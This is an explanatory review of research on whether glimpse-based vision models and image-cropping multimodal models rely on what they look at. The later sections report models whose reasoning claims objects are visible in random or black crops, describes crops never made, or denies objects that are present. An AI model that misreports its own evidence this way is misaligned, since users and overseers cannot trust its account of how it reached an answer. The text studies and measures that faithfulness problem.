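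### Human-like fixations and the answer

Pan and colleagues also tested how much EVA's answers depend on its glimpses, by replacing the fixations of trained models without changing their weights. The RAM and DRAM models in this test have both a fovea and a periphery.

| Fixations used | EVA | RAM | DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 79.8% | 61.6% | 62.2% |
| Its own, in shuffled order | 71.3% | 61.3% | 61.9% |
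| Random | 70.5% | 43.5% | 38.4% |
| Always the centre | 57.6% | 45.1% | 41.6% |
| Always one corner | 19.6% | 12.8% | 11.6% |

With random fixations, EVA's accuracy fell 9 points, RAM's 18 and DRAM's 24. EVA has the highest corrected score of the three, yet its accuracy depends least on where it chooses to look. It was right on 79.8% of images with its own fixations and 70.5% with random ones, so it must have been right both ways on at least half of them (79.8 + 70.5 − 100 = 50.3). For those images, as for many of AdaptiveNN's, a sensible-looking sequence may have little to do with the answer.

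Shuffling the glimpses lowers EVA's accuracy more than the others', leaving it barely higher than with random places. Pan and colleagues conclude that the order in which EVA gathers evidence is meaningful. That may be right, but shuffled and random glimpses both give the recurrent layers a kind of sequence that was absent from training, so some of the loss may come from unfamiliar jumps rather than missing evidence.

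The centre policy shows most clearly that human-like fixations need not be useful ones. It matches human gaze better than EVA's own fixations do on DTW and NSS, but EVA's accuracy falls by 22 points when it uses this policy. Giving EVA a real person's fixations would be a more direct test, which Pan and colleagues leave to future work.

Even when a model and a person look at the same spot, they may use different things there, as when BagNets recognised a tench by the fingers holding it. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that models that answer questions about images often attend to the right evidence but still answer wrongly. Conversely, a pattern unlike human gaze may still describe the model accurately. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025), the regions that mattered to two such models overlapped human attention by only about 1 percent,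 and the paper points out that a model's focus need not match people's.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, tested how well maps of human gaze explain vision networks. They measured faithfulness by removing or inserting image regions in the order given by the map and tracking the network's confidence. For two image classifiers, human maps were less faithful than Grad-CAM. For two networks that detect vehicles and people in driving scenes, human maps were mostly more faithful than existing saliency methods, although the people knew nothing about the networks. They then trained saliency maps to imitate human gaze, which generally made the maps more plausible but slightly less faithful for the classifiers, and improved both for the detectors. Similarity to human gaze can therefore be a useful sign of faithfulness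 for some tasks, but EVA is a classifier, and for the classifiers tested, the more human-like maps were generally less faithful.

### Can people predict a model from what it shows them?

If human-like glimpses make a model easier to understand, people who see them should be better at predicting its answers. No published study appears to have tested this with glimpse sequences. Pan and colleagues ran no user study, and the judges in the AdaptiveNN experiments only had to tell machine fixations from human ones. The nearest evidence comes from studies of heat maps and related explanations.

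*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a photograph with four heat maps, each for a different class, and had to pick the class the model had chosen. The class names were hidden, so general knowledge helped little. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

| Explanation and images | Model was right | Model was wrong |
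|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, bird species | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| BagNet, bird species | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 46.8% | 34.0% |

The BagNet result matters most for glimpse models because Saccader's classifier is based on BagNet. It shows that even an exact account of a model's evidence can be hard for people to use. BagNet's heat maps are exact, and participants only had to find the one with the strongest colours, but they still did poorly, probably because the maps for the leading classes look much alike.

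Explanations also made wrong answers more believable. In a separate task, participants judged one prediction at a time and accepted 54 to 67 percent of the incorrect ones, depending on the method and the images. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that HIVE's questions are unfair to models that compare an image with stored examples, partly because the questions leave out how strongly each example matched. That objection doesn't apply to the figures for BagNet and Grad-CAM.

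In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) had 1,150 participants study photographs with a classifier's answers and heat maps, then predict its answers on new photographs without maps. One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. After three rounds, people who had trained with Grad-CAM maps predicted its answers correctly 84.1 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for people who had trained without maps. Maps also helped people predict the answers of a leaf classifier. But none of the six heat-map methods helped people predict when a network would confuse kit foxes with red foxes.

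Colin and colleagues suspect that heat maps fail on the foxes because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. Knowing that a network uses the ears doesn't help if both foxes have ears and the difference lies in some detail of their shape. Glimpse sequences have the same limitation. They would probably expose a model that looks at the snow behind a wolf, unless the snow was already in the periphery, but would help much less with EVA's confusion of a dog with a cat. Pan and colleagues attribute that error to glimpses that kept returning to a region that was only partly informative. This is a reasonable explanation after the fact, but someone shown the same glimpses might not have predicted "cat".

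Perfectly correct locations may not be enough either. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict the answers of a simulated AI that classified curves by whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a valley. The researchers had set the rule, so they knew which stretch mattered. When the highlighting was fully correct, people predicted 69 percent of the answers, against 50 percent by chance. When it overlapped the right stretch by only 70 percent, accuracy was 54 percent. Even with correct highlighting, only 14 of 51 participants could describe the rule afterwards.

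Predicting whether a model will be right seems at least as hard. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) asked people to judge whether a model would answer a question about an image correctly. Their judgments were right 57.18 percent of the time without attention maps and 56.87 percent with them. The maps may contain little information about whether the answer is correct. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.001 between how concentrated a model's attention was and whether its answer was correct, even though hiding the most-attended patches lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points.

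Unlike these heat maps, a glimpse sequence can be shown as a series of crops, with the model's provisional answer after each one. EVA would suit such a study well because its random sampling yields different runs on the same photograph. With the provisional answers hidden, participants could see the crops from two runs, one that ended in "airplane" and one that ended in "dog", and say which was which. Recognising the object would not help them, because both runs would use the same photograph.

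## FoAViS: what happens when the glimpses are replaced

EVA's accuracy fell by 9 points when Pan and colleagues gave it random fixations, but their experiment can't separate the effect of lost evidence from that of unfamiliar input. Hassler and colleagues come closer with FoAViS, the Foveated Active Vision System, presented in October 2026. They trained one version that learns where to look and another that always looks at random places, then ran each on the other's kind of fixations.

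### Sharp at the fixation, coarse everywhere else

FoAViS normally takes four glimpses of an image, and the first is always at the centre. For each glimpse, it samples the image at 4,096 points, arranged in 64 rings of 64 points around the fixation. The radii of the rings range from 1 pixel to the width of the image. In this scheme, called log-polar sampling, the rings are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so the gaps between points grow in proportion to the distance from the fixation. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, neighbouring points are less than a pixel apart up to 11 pixels from the fixation, but 9 or 10 pixels apart at a distance of 100 pixels.

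When FoAViS fixates on the centre of a photograph, the outer rings reach all four corners, so every part of the image can affect the answer in coarse form. A later fixation on a dog's head doesn't rule out an influence from the lawn. Saccader's patches exclude much more of the image. But it is easier to tell what information FoAViS has used to choose each fixation, because the first is the same for every image and the policy chooses later ones using only the earlier glimpses.

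A convolutional network turns each glimpse into features, which FoAViS maps onto a grid of 64 by 64 positions aligned with the image. Each position has a separate memory of 128 numbers, which an LSTM cell updates after every glimpse. One group of layers uses this memory to produce the answer, and another, the policy head, uses it to produce a map of how probable each of the 4,096 positions is as the next fixation. In training, FoAViS draws the next fixation at random according to these probabilities, but for the reported accuracies it takes the most probable position. In a photograph of two dogs, the 2014 dog-breed model placed its fixation on the grass between them. FoAViS can avoid this because its map can have two separate peaks.

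The model can also use the same memory to label every pixel, a task called segmentation. Hassler and colleagues trained separate models on ImageNet, on cluttered digits, and on two segmentation datasets of everyday scenes, ADE20K and COCO-Stuff.

### Credit for each fixation

FoAViS learns its policy by policy gradient, as RAM does, but each fixation earns its own reward, which is the amount by which it lowers the loss:

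reward for fixation t = ℒₜ₋₁ − ℒₜ, where ℒₜ = −log(probability of the correct class after glimpse t)

Early glimpses usually lower the loss more than late ones. Hassler and colleagues therefore compare each reward with the average for the same step, so a fixation becomes more likely if it helped more than usual for that step.

In FoAViS, unlike in RAM and AdaptiveNN, a fixation gets no credit for what later glimpses achieve. The drawback is that a glimpse gets no reward if it only helps the model find the right place for the next one. But the fixations are easier to interpret, since anyone with the correct label can measure exactly what training rewarded.

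Hassler and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward by training policies for a single frozen ImageNet classifier. Some policies received the stepwise reward, and others received one reward for the whole sequence, based on the final loss. Because the classifier was frozen, any difference in accuracy had to come from the fixations. With four glimpses, the number used in training, accuracy was 65.9 percent with the stepwise reward and 65.3 percent with the single reward. With ten glimpses, the figures were 66.6 and 64.2 percent, while random locations gave 65.8 percent. The single-reward policy had become worse than chance at choosing where to look, and a plot of its fixations would not show where in the sequence this began.

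### Reading a sequence by its predictions

One can inspect FoAViS's probability map and memory as well as its fixations. The map shows which other places the policy might have chosen, but trained maps are so concentrated on one spot that Hassler and colleagues plot the scores before they are converted into probabilities. Comparing the memory before and after each glimpse in their ImageNet examples shows that later glimpses change it mainly in a disc around the new fixation. The features stored there can still contain information from elsewhere, because the convolutional network combines distant parts of the glimpse.

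The prediction after each glimpse is the most useful of these records. It is meaningful because training penalises wrong answers at every step, not just the last. In an earlier version, where training penalised only errors in the final prediction, accuracy after one glimpse was 9 points lower.

In one published example, FoAViS classifies a photograph of a lion correctly at first and then gets it wrong. The probabilities below are from the paper, and the losses and rewards follow from them.

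| Glimpse | Lion | Grey fox | Loss | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (centre) | 95% | – | 0.05 | – |
| 2 | 32% | 42% | 1.14 | −1.09 |
| 3 | 23% | 56% | 1.47 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 2% | 68% | 3.91 | −2.44 |

From the central glimpse alone, the model confidently and correctly answered "lion". The second glimpse lowered "lion" by 63 points and put "grey fox" ahead, and the other two moved the prediction further in the same direction. An explanation of why the answer changed should therefore start with what the second glimpse contained. The reward is instead worst for the fourth glimpse, where "lion" lost only 21 points, because a logarithm magnifies changes near zero. The four fixations alone don't show that the model started with the right answer.

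Hassler and colleagues chose their examples to show how much predictions can change, so the lion example is not typical. On average, FoAViS's predictions improve with every glimpse.

A stepwise change also depends on the glimpses before it. The fourth glimpse might have had little effect on the prediction for the lion photograph if the second and third had not already weakened the correct answer. One could check this by leaving out the second glimpse and running the model on the rest.

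In other models, a rising probability may not mean that the evidence has improved. *MambaEye* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2025) trains a classifier to be more confident as it covers more of the image. The classifier processes small patches from random locations and gives a prediction after each one. If the patches so far cover 30 percent of an ImageNet photograph, the training target for the correct class is about 0.30, and at 60 percent coverage it is about 0.60. A patch of blank sky therefore raises the target as much as a patch of a dog's face, if both add the same amount of coverage. In FoAViS, the target is full confidence in the correct class at every step.

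### Swapping the fixations

The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of both versions of FoAViS, in percent. Every sequence has four glimpses, including the central one, except in the first row.

| Fixations | Model trained with its own policy | Model trained on random locations |
|---|---|---|
| Centre only | 58.8 | 59.0 |
| Random | 63.3 | 63.7 |
| Fixed triangle | 65.3 | 65.0 |
| Policy learned on ADE20K | 65.5 | 64.7 |
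| Saliency rule | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| Policy learned on ImageNet | 68.5 | 66.3 |

The triangle's corners are at the same three places in every photograph. The saliency rule places each fixation where the classifier's last feature layer is most active, but at least a quarter of the image's width from earlier fixations. Without this minimum distance, the rule's accuracy with the first model falls from 66.7 to 64.5 percent.

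The first model's own fixations add 9.7 points over the central glimpse alone, and random ones add 4.5, so nearly half of the improvement comes from having more glimpses, wherever they fall. The triangle, which ignores the photograph's content, achieves two thirds of the improvement. Choosing locations for each photograph adds about 3 more points.

Some of those points come from the model's adaptation to its own policy. Switching from random to learned fixations raises accuracy by 5.2 points for the first model but only 2.6 for the second, which had never trained with learned fixations. The locations are the same, so the additional 2.6 points must come from differences between the models. Hassler and colleagues suggest that training on informative glimpses produces better features, or that the memory gets better at combining them. Either way, the drop from 68.5 to 63.3 percent overstates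 how much more evidence the learned locations contain.

The first model scored 63.3 percent on random locations, almost as much as the 63.7 percent of the model trained only on them. Unfamiliar fixations thus did it little harm overall. It had mainly become better at using the glimpses its own policy provides.

On COCO-Stuff, where the model has to label the whole scene, its own choice of fixations matters less. The overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over 171 classes, was 24.9 percent with either the model's own fixations or the ImageNet policy's, 24.5 with the triangle and 23.4 with random locations. The share of pixels labelled correctly was about a point higher with the model's own fixations than with the ImageNet policy's. A policy trained to name single objects was therefore nearly as good for labelling whole scenes as the policy trained for that task.

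### When the evidence is in one place

For the digit task, Hassler and colleagues put one handwritten digit among five letters on a black canvas. The digit covers 1.6 percent of the canvas, and the letters carry no information about it. Accuracy was 76.4 percent after the central glimpse and 99.4 percent after three more at learned locations. A separate model trained and run on random locations reached 90.6 percent with four glimpses.

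The three learned glimpses reduced the error rate from 23.6 to 0.6 percent, eliminating about 97 percent of the errors that remained after the central glimpse. On ImageNet they reduced it from 41.2 to 31.5 percent, eliminating less than a quarter. The difference makes sense because an ImageNet object often fills much of the photograph, and its surroundings also give clues. A glimpse sequence explains more when the evidence is in one small place, as with digits or AdaptiveNN's road signs, than when many parts of the image each provide enough evidence.

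In one published example, FoAViS misclassified a 5 as a 2 through the first three glimpses, giving "5" a probability of 9 to 14 percent. After the fourth glimpse, that probability rose to 100 percent. We can be fairly confident that the fourth glimpse supplied the deciding evidence in this case.

Even so, FoAViS classified 76.4 percent of the digits correctly after the central glimpse and 99.4 percent after all four, so it must have been right both times on at least 75.8 percent. A reader can identify those images from the stepwise predictions but not from the fixations alone.

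### Do separate training runs agree?

Hassler and colleagues trained each model three times from different random starting points. To compare two runs, they gave both the same sequence of earlier fixations on the same image and measured the distance between their next fixations. Runs on the same task were closer to each other than to runs on other tasks, but the average distance was at least 20 percent of the image's width. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, that is about 45 pixels, or four times the radius of the fully sharp area. By comparison, two random points in a square are about half its width apart on average. The distances between runs grew as the sequences got longer.

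Accuracy across the three ImageNet runs had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, so different choices evidently work about equally well. Hassler and colleagues conclude that a task has no single correct policy.

This limits what a fixation can explain. Suppose one run looks at a zebra's head and another at its flank, and both answer "zebra". That counts against the general claim that a model needs to see the head to recognise a zebra, but the first run may still need it, having learned to rely on it. A test would give the first run the second run's fixations and record how its answer changes on each photograph. The paper reports such swaps between tasks and between the two versions of FoAViS, but not between runs of the same learned-policy model.

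The disagreement also limits what can be concluded from the probability maps. One run may put nearly all of its probability on one spot while an equally accurate run gives the highest probability to another. A sharp peak therefore shows where a particular policy is likely to look, but it doesn't establish that the location is especially informative.

Agreement between runs is better evidence that a location is useful for the task, but runs can also agree because they favour the same parts of the image, whatever it shows. All the policies avoid the edges, where much of the sharp area would fall outside the image. The ImageNet policies concentrate their fixations in a ring around the centre. The segmentation policies spread theirs more widely but tend to avoid the top and bottom, which often show only sky or ground. A useful baseline for agreement would be the distance between one run's fixation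 on a photograph and another run's fixation on a different photograph.

Runs can also agree because of a shared error. In the COCO-Stuff experiments, a setting carried over from other datasets gave pixels that show people only a tenth of the normal weight in the loss, and therefore in the reward. If all three runs rarely looked at people, the reason could be this setting rather than a lack of useful information. Hassler and colleagues disclose the error and note that it affected all the COCO-Stuff models equally, so comparisons between them remain valid.

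The policies also learned when to go back to an earlier location. On photographs, a location's score rises until the model looks there, drops sharply, and then partly recovers. The reward has no explicit term for repeated fixations, but a second look at the same place usually reduces the loss less than a look somewhere new. On the digit task, the policy tends to stay on the digit once it has found it. Repeated fixations there may add little, and they don't guarantee a correct answer. In one failure, FoAViS correctly classified the digit as 9 after the central glimpse, but its other three fixations all fell on one spot, and after each of them it classified the digit as 8 with at least 85 percent confidence.

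### Sensible fixations from a damaged model

FoAViS's policy head uses the memory, but a block called a stop-gradient prevents the head's reward from changing the memory or the network that computes the features. Only the classification or segmentation loss trains those parts. Hassler and colleagues added the stop-gradient after finding that training everything on both signals failed badly.

Without the block, ImageNet accuracy halfway through the normal training schedule was 25.5 percent instead of 61.6, and the ADE20K score fell from 24.3 to 18.1. The learned fixations were much less affected. Hassler and colleagues tested them on a frozen model that had trained on random locations. Fixations from the ImageNet model without the block beat random ones by 1.4 points, compared with 2.5 for the normal model's. On the other three datasets, the fixations learned without the block were about as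 good as the normal ones. Most of the damage was to recognition. After the central glimpse, which the policy does not choose, the ImageNet model without the block was right only 21.4 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for the normal model.

The likely cause is that the policy became almost deterministic. Most training examples then sent practically no policy signal into the memory, while 0.2 to 1.4 percent of them supplied between a third and a little over half of the total. Keeping the policy more random restored ImageNet accuracy to 61.9 percent. Hassler and colleagues don't know which property of these concentrated signals causes the problem. But the experiment shows that a policy can choose informative places for a classifier that can't use them well, so sensible fixations are weak evidence that the model recognises what is there.

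### CanViT: fixations that follow a rule

In *CanViT*, Berreby, Du and colleagues (2026) avoid these problems by leaving the policy out of the main training. Their vision transformer takes glimpses of 128 by 128 pixels, each showing anything from the whole image to a small part of it. It stores information from the glimpses in a "canvas", a grid of features aligned with the image. They trained it on about a billion glimpses, with random positions and zoom levels, to reproduce the features that DINOv3, a large pretrained network, computes from the full image. This also trains it to fill in missing detail, so the canvas can contain detailed predictions about a region that no close-up glimpse has covered.

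At test time, CanViT's glimpses follow a rule. The main rule starts with the whole image, then takes its four quarters and then 16 smaller tiles, with each set in random order. With additional training on ImageNet labels, CanViT reached 84.5 percent accuracy, higher than AdaptiveNN's 82.2. But a plot of its fixations wouldn't explain a particular answer, because the rule produces the same kind of sequence whatever the image shows.

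Berreby and colleagues also tested other rules on a version whose weights stayed frozen after the original training. These are its ImageNet accuracies, in percent:

| Rule | 1 glimpse | 2 | 5 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, then quarters and tiles | 76.8 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 81.1 |
| Whole image, then random glimpses | 76.8 | 78.5 | 80.1 | 81.1 |
| Same glimpses as the first rule, smallest first | 32.2 | 49.0 | 68.2 | 79.8 |
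| Whole image every time | 76.8 | 77.9 | 78.0 | 77.2 |

Once the model had seen the whole image, random glimpses eventually worked as well as systematic ones. But starting with the smallest tiles left accuracy more than a point lower even after all 21 glimpses, so an unordered set of boxes would leave out the order, which affects the answer.

The last row is a control that would be useful for any glimpse model. When CanViT processed the whole image a second time, its accuracy rose by 1.1 points without receiving any new pixels. A second glimpse at one of the quarters raised accuracy by 1.8 points, so more than half of that gain may come from further processing rather than the new location. The effect could be smaller in FoAViS, which computes each glimpse's features without using its memory, whereas CanViT's canvas influences how it processes the next glimpse. One could test this by giving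 FoAViS the central glimpse twice and comparing the change in its prediction with the change after a learned second glimpse.

Some of CanViT's fixations do depend on the image. For segmentation on ADE20K, one rule directs the next glimpse to the tile where the model's current labels are least certain, so these fixations at least show where the model was unsure. Berreby and colleagues also trained policies for this task after freezing the rest of the model. The best policy scored 42.7 percent after two glimpses, compared with 42.2 for the uncertainty rule and 41.3 for a random quarter. After five glimpses, when the uncertainty rule had covered all four quarters, the learned policy led by only 0.3 points. For a model with good features and memory, where it looks seems to matter mostly when it gets very few glimpses.

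A rule can also choose fixations without using what the model has recognised so far. Caccavella, Fra and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Semantic Understanding from Digital Foveation*, compute a saliency map from a shrunken copy of the image and look at its peaks in turn, avoiding earlier locations. During training, they instead took glimpses at labelled objects. A fixation in their system shows that a place stood out visually, which may have little to do with whether it was useful. But the label at each pixel comes from a weighted average of the predictions from the glimpses that cover it, so one can calculate how much each glimpse contributed there.

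## Multimodal models that crop and zoom into images

Most people now encounter models that examine an image piece by piece through chatbots. A multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text, can request an enlarged crop of a photograph while reasoning, use the detail it shows, and then request another. OpenAI made this widely available in April 2025 with the models o3 and o4-mini. *Thinking with images* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how these models crop, enlarge and rotate a user's picture, and reports 95.7 percent accuracy on V*, a set of 191 questions about small objects in large photographs.

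OpenAI has since removed both models from ChatGPT and never published in detail how they worked, so much of the evidence comes from open systems that do something similar. An influential one is DeepEyes (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which was built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small open model.

### From the whole image to a crop

DeepEyes answers a question about an image as follows:

1. It converts the whole image into visual tokens, as a vision transformer does. These go into the context, the material the model can draw on as it writes, together with the question.
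2. It writes some reasoning, then either answers or requests a crop by writing the coordinates of a box.
3. An ordinary program cuts that box out of the original image.
4. The crop becomes more visual tokens, which join the end of the context, and the model returns to step 2.

When a language model controlled a robot arm using AdaptiveNN's glimpses, a separate policy network chose those glimpses. DeepEyes writes its crop coordinates as text, so the same network chooses where to look and writes the answer.

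These models differ from most glimpse models mainly in keeping the whole image in the context. Any detail that survives the first encoding can influence the answer directly, whatever the model crops later. The first encoding can also be quite sharp. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows its model enough tokens for a whole image of about 8 megapixels. Photographs in the V* test average about 4 megapixels, so a typical one needs no shrinking, and a crop makes the object larger without adding detail. Images in HR-Bench 8K, another common test, average 39 megapixels, so a crop can restore detail that the first encoding lost.

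### Training from the final answer

Zheng and colleagues had no examples of good crops to imitate. They trained DeepEyes by policy gradient, with a reward for the whole attempt:

reward = accuracy + format + bonus, with the bonus only if the answer is right and the model made at least one crop

The format term penalises badly structured output. The bonus is there because the untrained model tended not to crop and often selected poor regions when it did.

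DeepEyes makes 16 attempts at each question, and the training rule compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose the question is what colour a cart is, a right answer earns 1, the bonus is 0.5, and there are only four attempts. Leaving out the format term, the average reward is 1.0:

| Attempt | Reward | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|
| Crops the cart, answers correctly | 1.5 | +0.5 |
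| Crops a wall, answers correctly | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Makes no crop, answers correctly | 1.0 | 0 |
| Crops the cart, answers wrongly | 0 | −1.0 |

The rule encourages the crop of the wall exactly as much as the useful crop of the cart. RAM's reward had the same weakness, but a RAM that never found the digit would usually get the answer wrong. DeepEyes can crop the wall and still identify the cart's colour from the whole image.

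Zhao and colleagues repeated the training and tested the model during training. Its accuracy on V* without crops rose from 71.9 to 83.3 percent, and its final accuracy with crops was 85.5 percent, so most of what it learned evidently did not require cropping.

### Do the crops contain the object?

In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o each crop with its question and had it judge whether the crop clearly showed anything the question asked about. An answer counted as having a relevant crop if at least one of its crops passed this test. The table gives percentages of all questions. CodeV is Hou and colleagues' own model, and Pixel-Reasoner and Thyme are other open models of about the same size.

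| Model | V*: right | V*: right, with a relevant crop | HR-Bench 8K: right | HR-Bench 8K: right, with a relevant crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8 | 49.7 | 69.1 | 6.7 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6 | 34.1 | 68.5 | 7.6 |
| Thyme | 82.7 | 7.0 | 71.2 | 1.2 |
| CodeV | 84.8 | 68.0 | 71.3 | 13.3 |

About two in five of DeepEyes's right answers on V*, and nine in ten on HR-Bench 8K, had no relevant crop. Some of these answers may have had no crop at all. Missing crops are the main reason for Thyme's low figures, since it rarely ran the cropping tool and sometimes described a crop it had never made. DeepEyes cropped on every V* question when Zhao and colleagues ran it. If it did so here too, about two in five of its right answers on V* followed only irrelevant crops. In another test, it did not crop on 19 percent of the questions, and a similar rate here would make that share smaller.

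The results also depend on who judges whether a crop contains the object. In Zhao and colleagues' study, four human annotators found the object in 66 percent of DeepEyes's first crops on V* and 52 percent of Pixel-Reasoner's. An automatic judge agreed with them only moderately about the models' own crops, which often cut off part of the object.

The kind of question makes an even larger difference. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to judge whether a model's crops supported its answer. DeepEyes's crops did so in 76 percent of V* questions about one object's attributes, but in only 10 percent of those about the relative positions of two objects. A crop of one object can show its colour but not where it is relative to the other object.

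### What the models write about their crops

A relevant crop is of little use if the model describes it wrongly. Zhao and colleagues stopped each model after its first request on V* and returned either a crop centred on the object or a random crop without it. They checked whether the next piece of reasoning treated the object as visible.

DeepEyes wrote as if the object were there for 98.8 percent of the random crops and 98.0 percent of the plain black images used in place of crops. Pixel-Reasoner did so for 56.9 percent of the random crops and 95.1 percent of the black images. CodeV almost never reported an absent object, but it wrote that the object was not visible in 87.9 percent of the crops centred on it. Human annotators who checked a sample agreed with the automatic scoring 95.6 percent of the time.

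On 88 percent of V* questions, DeepEyes's reasoning contained an answer before the first crop arrived, and 95 percent of those answers became the final one. In one case, it wrote that a cart was green, with a green body and green handles, before asking to zoom in. During the repeated training run, the rate at which the model reported the object in crops that did not contain it rose from 52 to 100 percent.

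### Replacing the crops

The replacement test used on FoAViS's fixations also works here, and it is easier to run because a program delivers the crops. When Liu and colleagues replaced DeepEyes's crops with regions that barely overlapped them and left its written reasoning unchanged, accuracy on V* fell by 1.05 points. When they kept the crops and put mistakes in the written reasoning, accuracy fell by 13.09 points. That reasoning often already contains the answer, so the larger drop partly reflects the model's tendency to stick to what it has written.

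Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested six open models. They returned a random crop of the same shape for every request, and the model was free to react. These are the accuracies on V*, in percent:

| Model | No cropping tool | Own crops | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
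| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 |

On this test, DeepEyes's crops made no difference to its accuracy. The large falls in the last three rows are harder to interpret. Removing the tool from Mini-o3 lowers its accuracy by 5.5 points, but giving it wrong crops lowers it by 64, so missing evidence can't explain most of that larger loss. When a crop didn't match the request, these models often requested another, and Mini-o3 reached its limit on requests in 85 percent of cases. When Wang and colleagues forced an answer at the limit, accuracy recovered only partly. The content of the crops clearly affects these models, but the falls greatly overstate how much information they normally get from them.

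To isolate the content of a single crop, Wang and colleagues froze everything the model had written and made it answer at once, first with the real crop in the context and then with a random one. They measured the gap g between the probability of the correct option and that of the strongest wrong one:

visual evidence gain = g(real crop) − g(random crop)

For DeepEyes, g rose by an average of 0.412 after a real crop and by 0.359 after a random one. The gain is the difference, 0.053, so nearly nine tenths of the rise did not depend on what the crop showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the average rises were 0.200 and 0.001, so almost all of the rise came from the crop's content.

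Wang and colleagues classed 71 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's V* answers as ones where the crops contributed nothing, mostly because the model was nearly certain before it cropped. The figure was 73 percent for DeepEyes and 35 percent for Mini-o3. A random crop did not lower the model's confidence, and nobody tested a crop that contradicted its answer, so it is unclear whether crops made after the model is nearly certain serve as a double check.

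### Leading models on harder images

Wang and colleagues could not test closed models such as o3 because OpenAI does not let outsiders alter the crops inside its system. *VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by supplying its own cropping tool, which can be set to return black images. It also adds 300 new questions about crowded street views, shelves, maps and documents. In 297 of them, the relevant object takes up no more than 1 percent of the image.

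| Model | VisualNeedle: no tool | VisualNeedle: black crops | VisualNeedle: real crops | V*: black crops | V*: real crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.3% | 12.0% | 56.0% | 84.3% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.1% | 13.3% | 48.0% | 87.4% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.3% | 8.3% | 31.2% | 75.9% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 15.0% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 80.6% | 93.7% |

On V*, Gemini 3.1 Pro answers 84 percent of questions correctly even when all its crops are black. On VisualNeedle, the same model with the same tool gets most of its right answers only when the crops are real. Whether a model uses its crops therefore depends heavily on whether the answer is already readable in the whole image, and is not a fixed property of the model. The low figures for DeepEyes come largely from a test where the answer is often readable without cropping.

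Black crops can themselves disrupt a model, as can the blanks in other occlusion tests. On HR-Bench, Qwen3.5-Plus scored 38.5 percent with the whole image and black crops, lower than the 47.5 percent it scored with only the question text. This matters less on VisualNeedle because accuracy without any tool is also low.

A crop can also contain the object without leading to the right answer. On VisualNeedle, at least one crop fully contained the object in 77.0 percent of GPT-5.4's runs, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77.8 percent. But GPT-5.4 answered correctly in only 31.2 percent of runs, so in at least 45.8 percent it cropped to the object and still answered wrongly. It averaged 11 crops per question and, in runs where a crop contained the object, made nearly 10 more after the first such crop.

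GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro date from early 2026, and newer models have since replaced them as the leading models. The contrast between the two tests is likely to hold even as scores change, because it depends on what the model can read in the image before the first crop. A newer model that takes in more detail at the start would need crops for fewer questions.

### Rewarding better crops

The obvious remedy for irrelevant crops is to reward relevant ones, as CodeV does. During training, a second model takes the question and each crop and scores whether the crop offers useful evidence. The reward is a weighted sum of the answer's score and the crops' average score, with more weight on the answer. CodeV both answered correctly and used a relevant crop on 68.0 percent of V* questions, compared with 49.7 percent for DeepEyes, which had the same overall accuracy.

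That improvement is partly to be expected, because the training reward and the evaluation measure almost the same thing. Other tests show a smaller change. When Hou and colleagues blanked or replaced the crops, CodeV's final answer changed in 8 to 10 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 6 percent for DeepEyes. The reward also explains how CodeV could learn to crop the object and then say it wasn't there. The judging model is never given CodeV's reasoning, so a false description of a good crop doesn't lower the reward. Nor does a second crop of the same object, since the reward averages over crops.

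Liu and colleagues set a stricter condition. Another model has to answer the question correctly from the crops alone, which gives a sufficiency score s of 1 or 0. They multiply it by a measure of compactness:

extra reward = α × s × (average crop size in the group / this attempt's crop size)

α is a constant, and size is the number of visual tokens in an attempt's crops. If the group averages 600 tokens, a sufficient crop of 300 earns 2α and one of 1,200 earns 0.5α. Without the compactness term, the model learned to crop very large regions, even the entire image, which is always sufficient.

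With both terms, the crops were sufficient for 75.9 percent of V* questions, up from 41.0 percent for Pixel-Reasoner, whose design the new model follows. The answers depended only slightly more on the crops. Wrong crops lowered accuracy by 3.7 points instead of 1.6, while mistakes planted in the text lowered it by 17.8 points.

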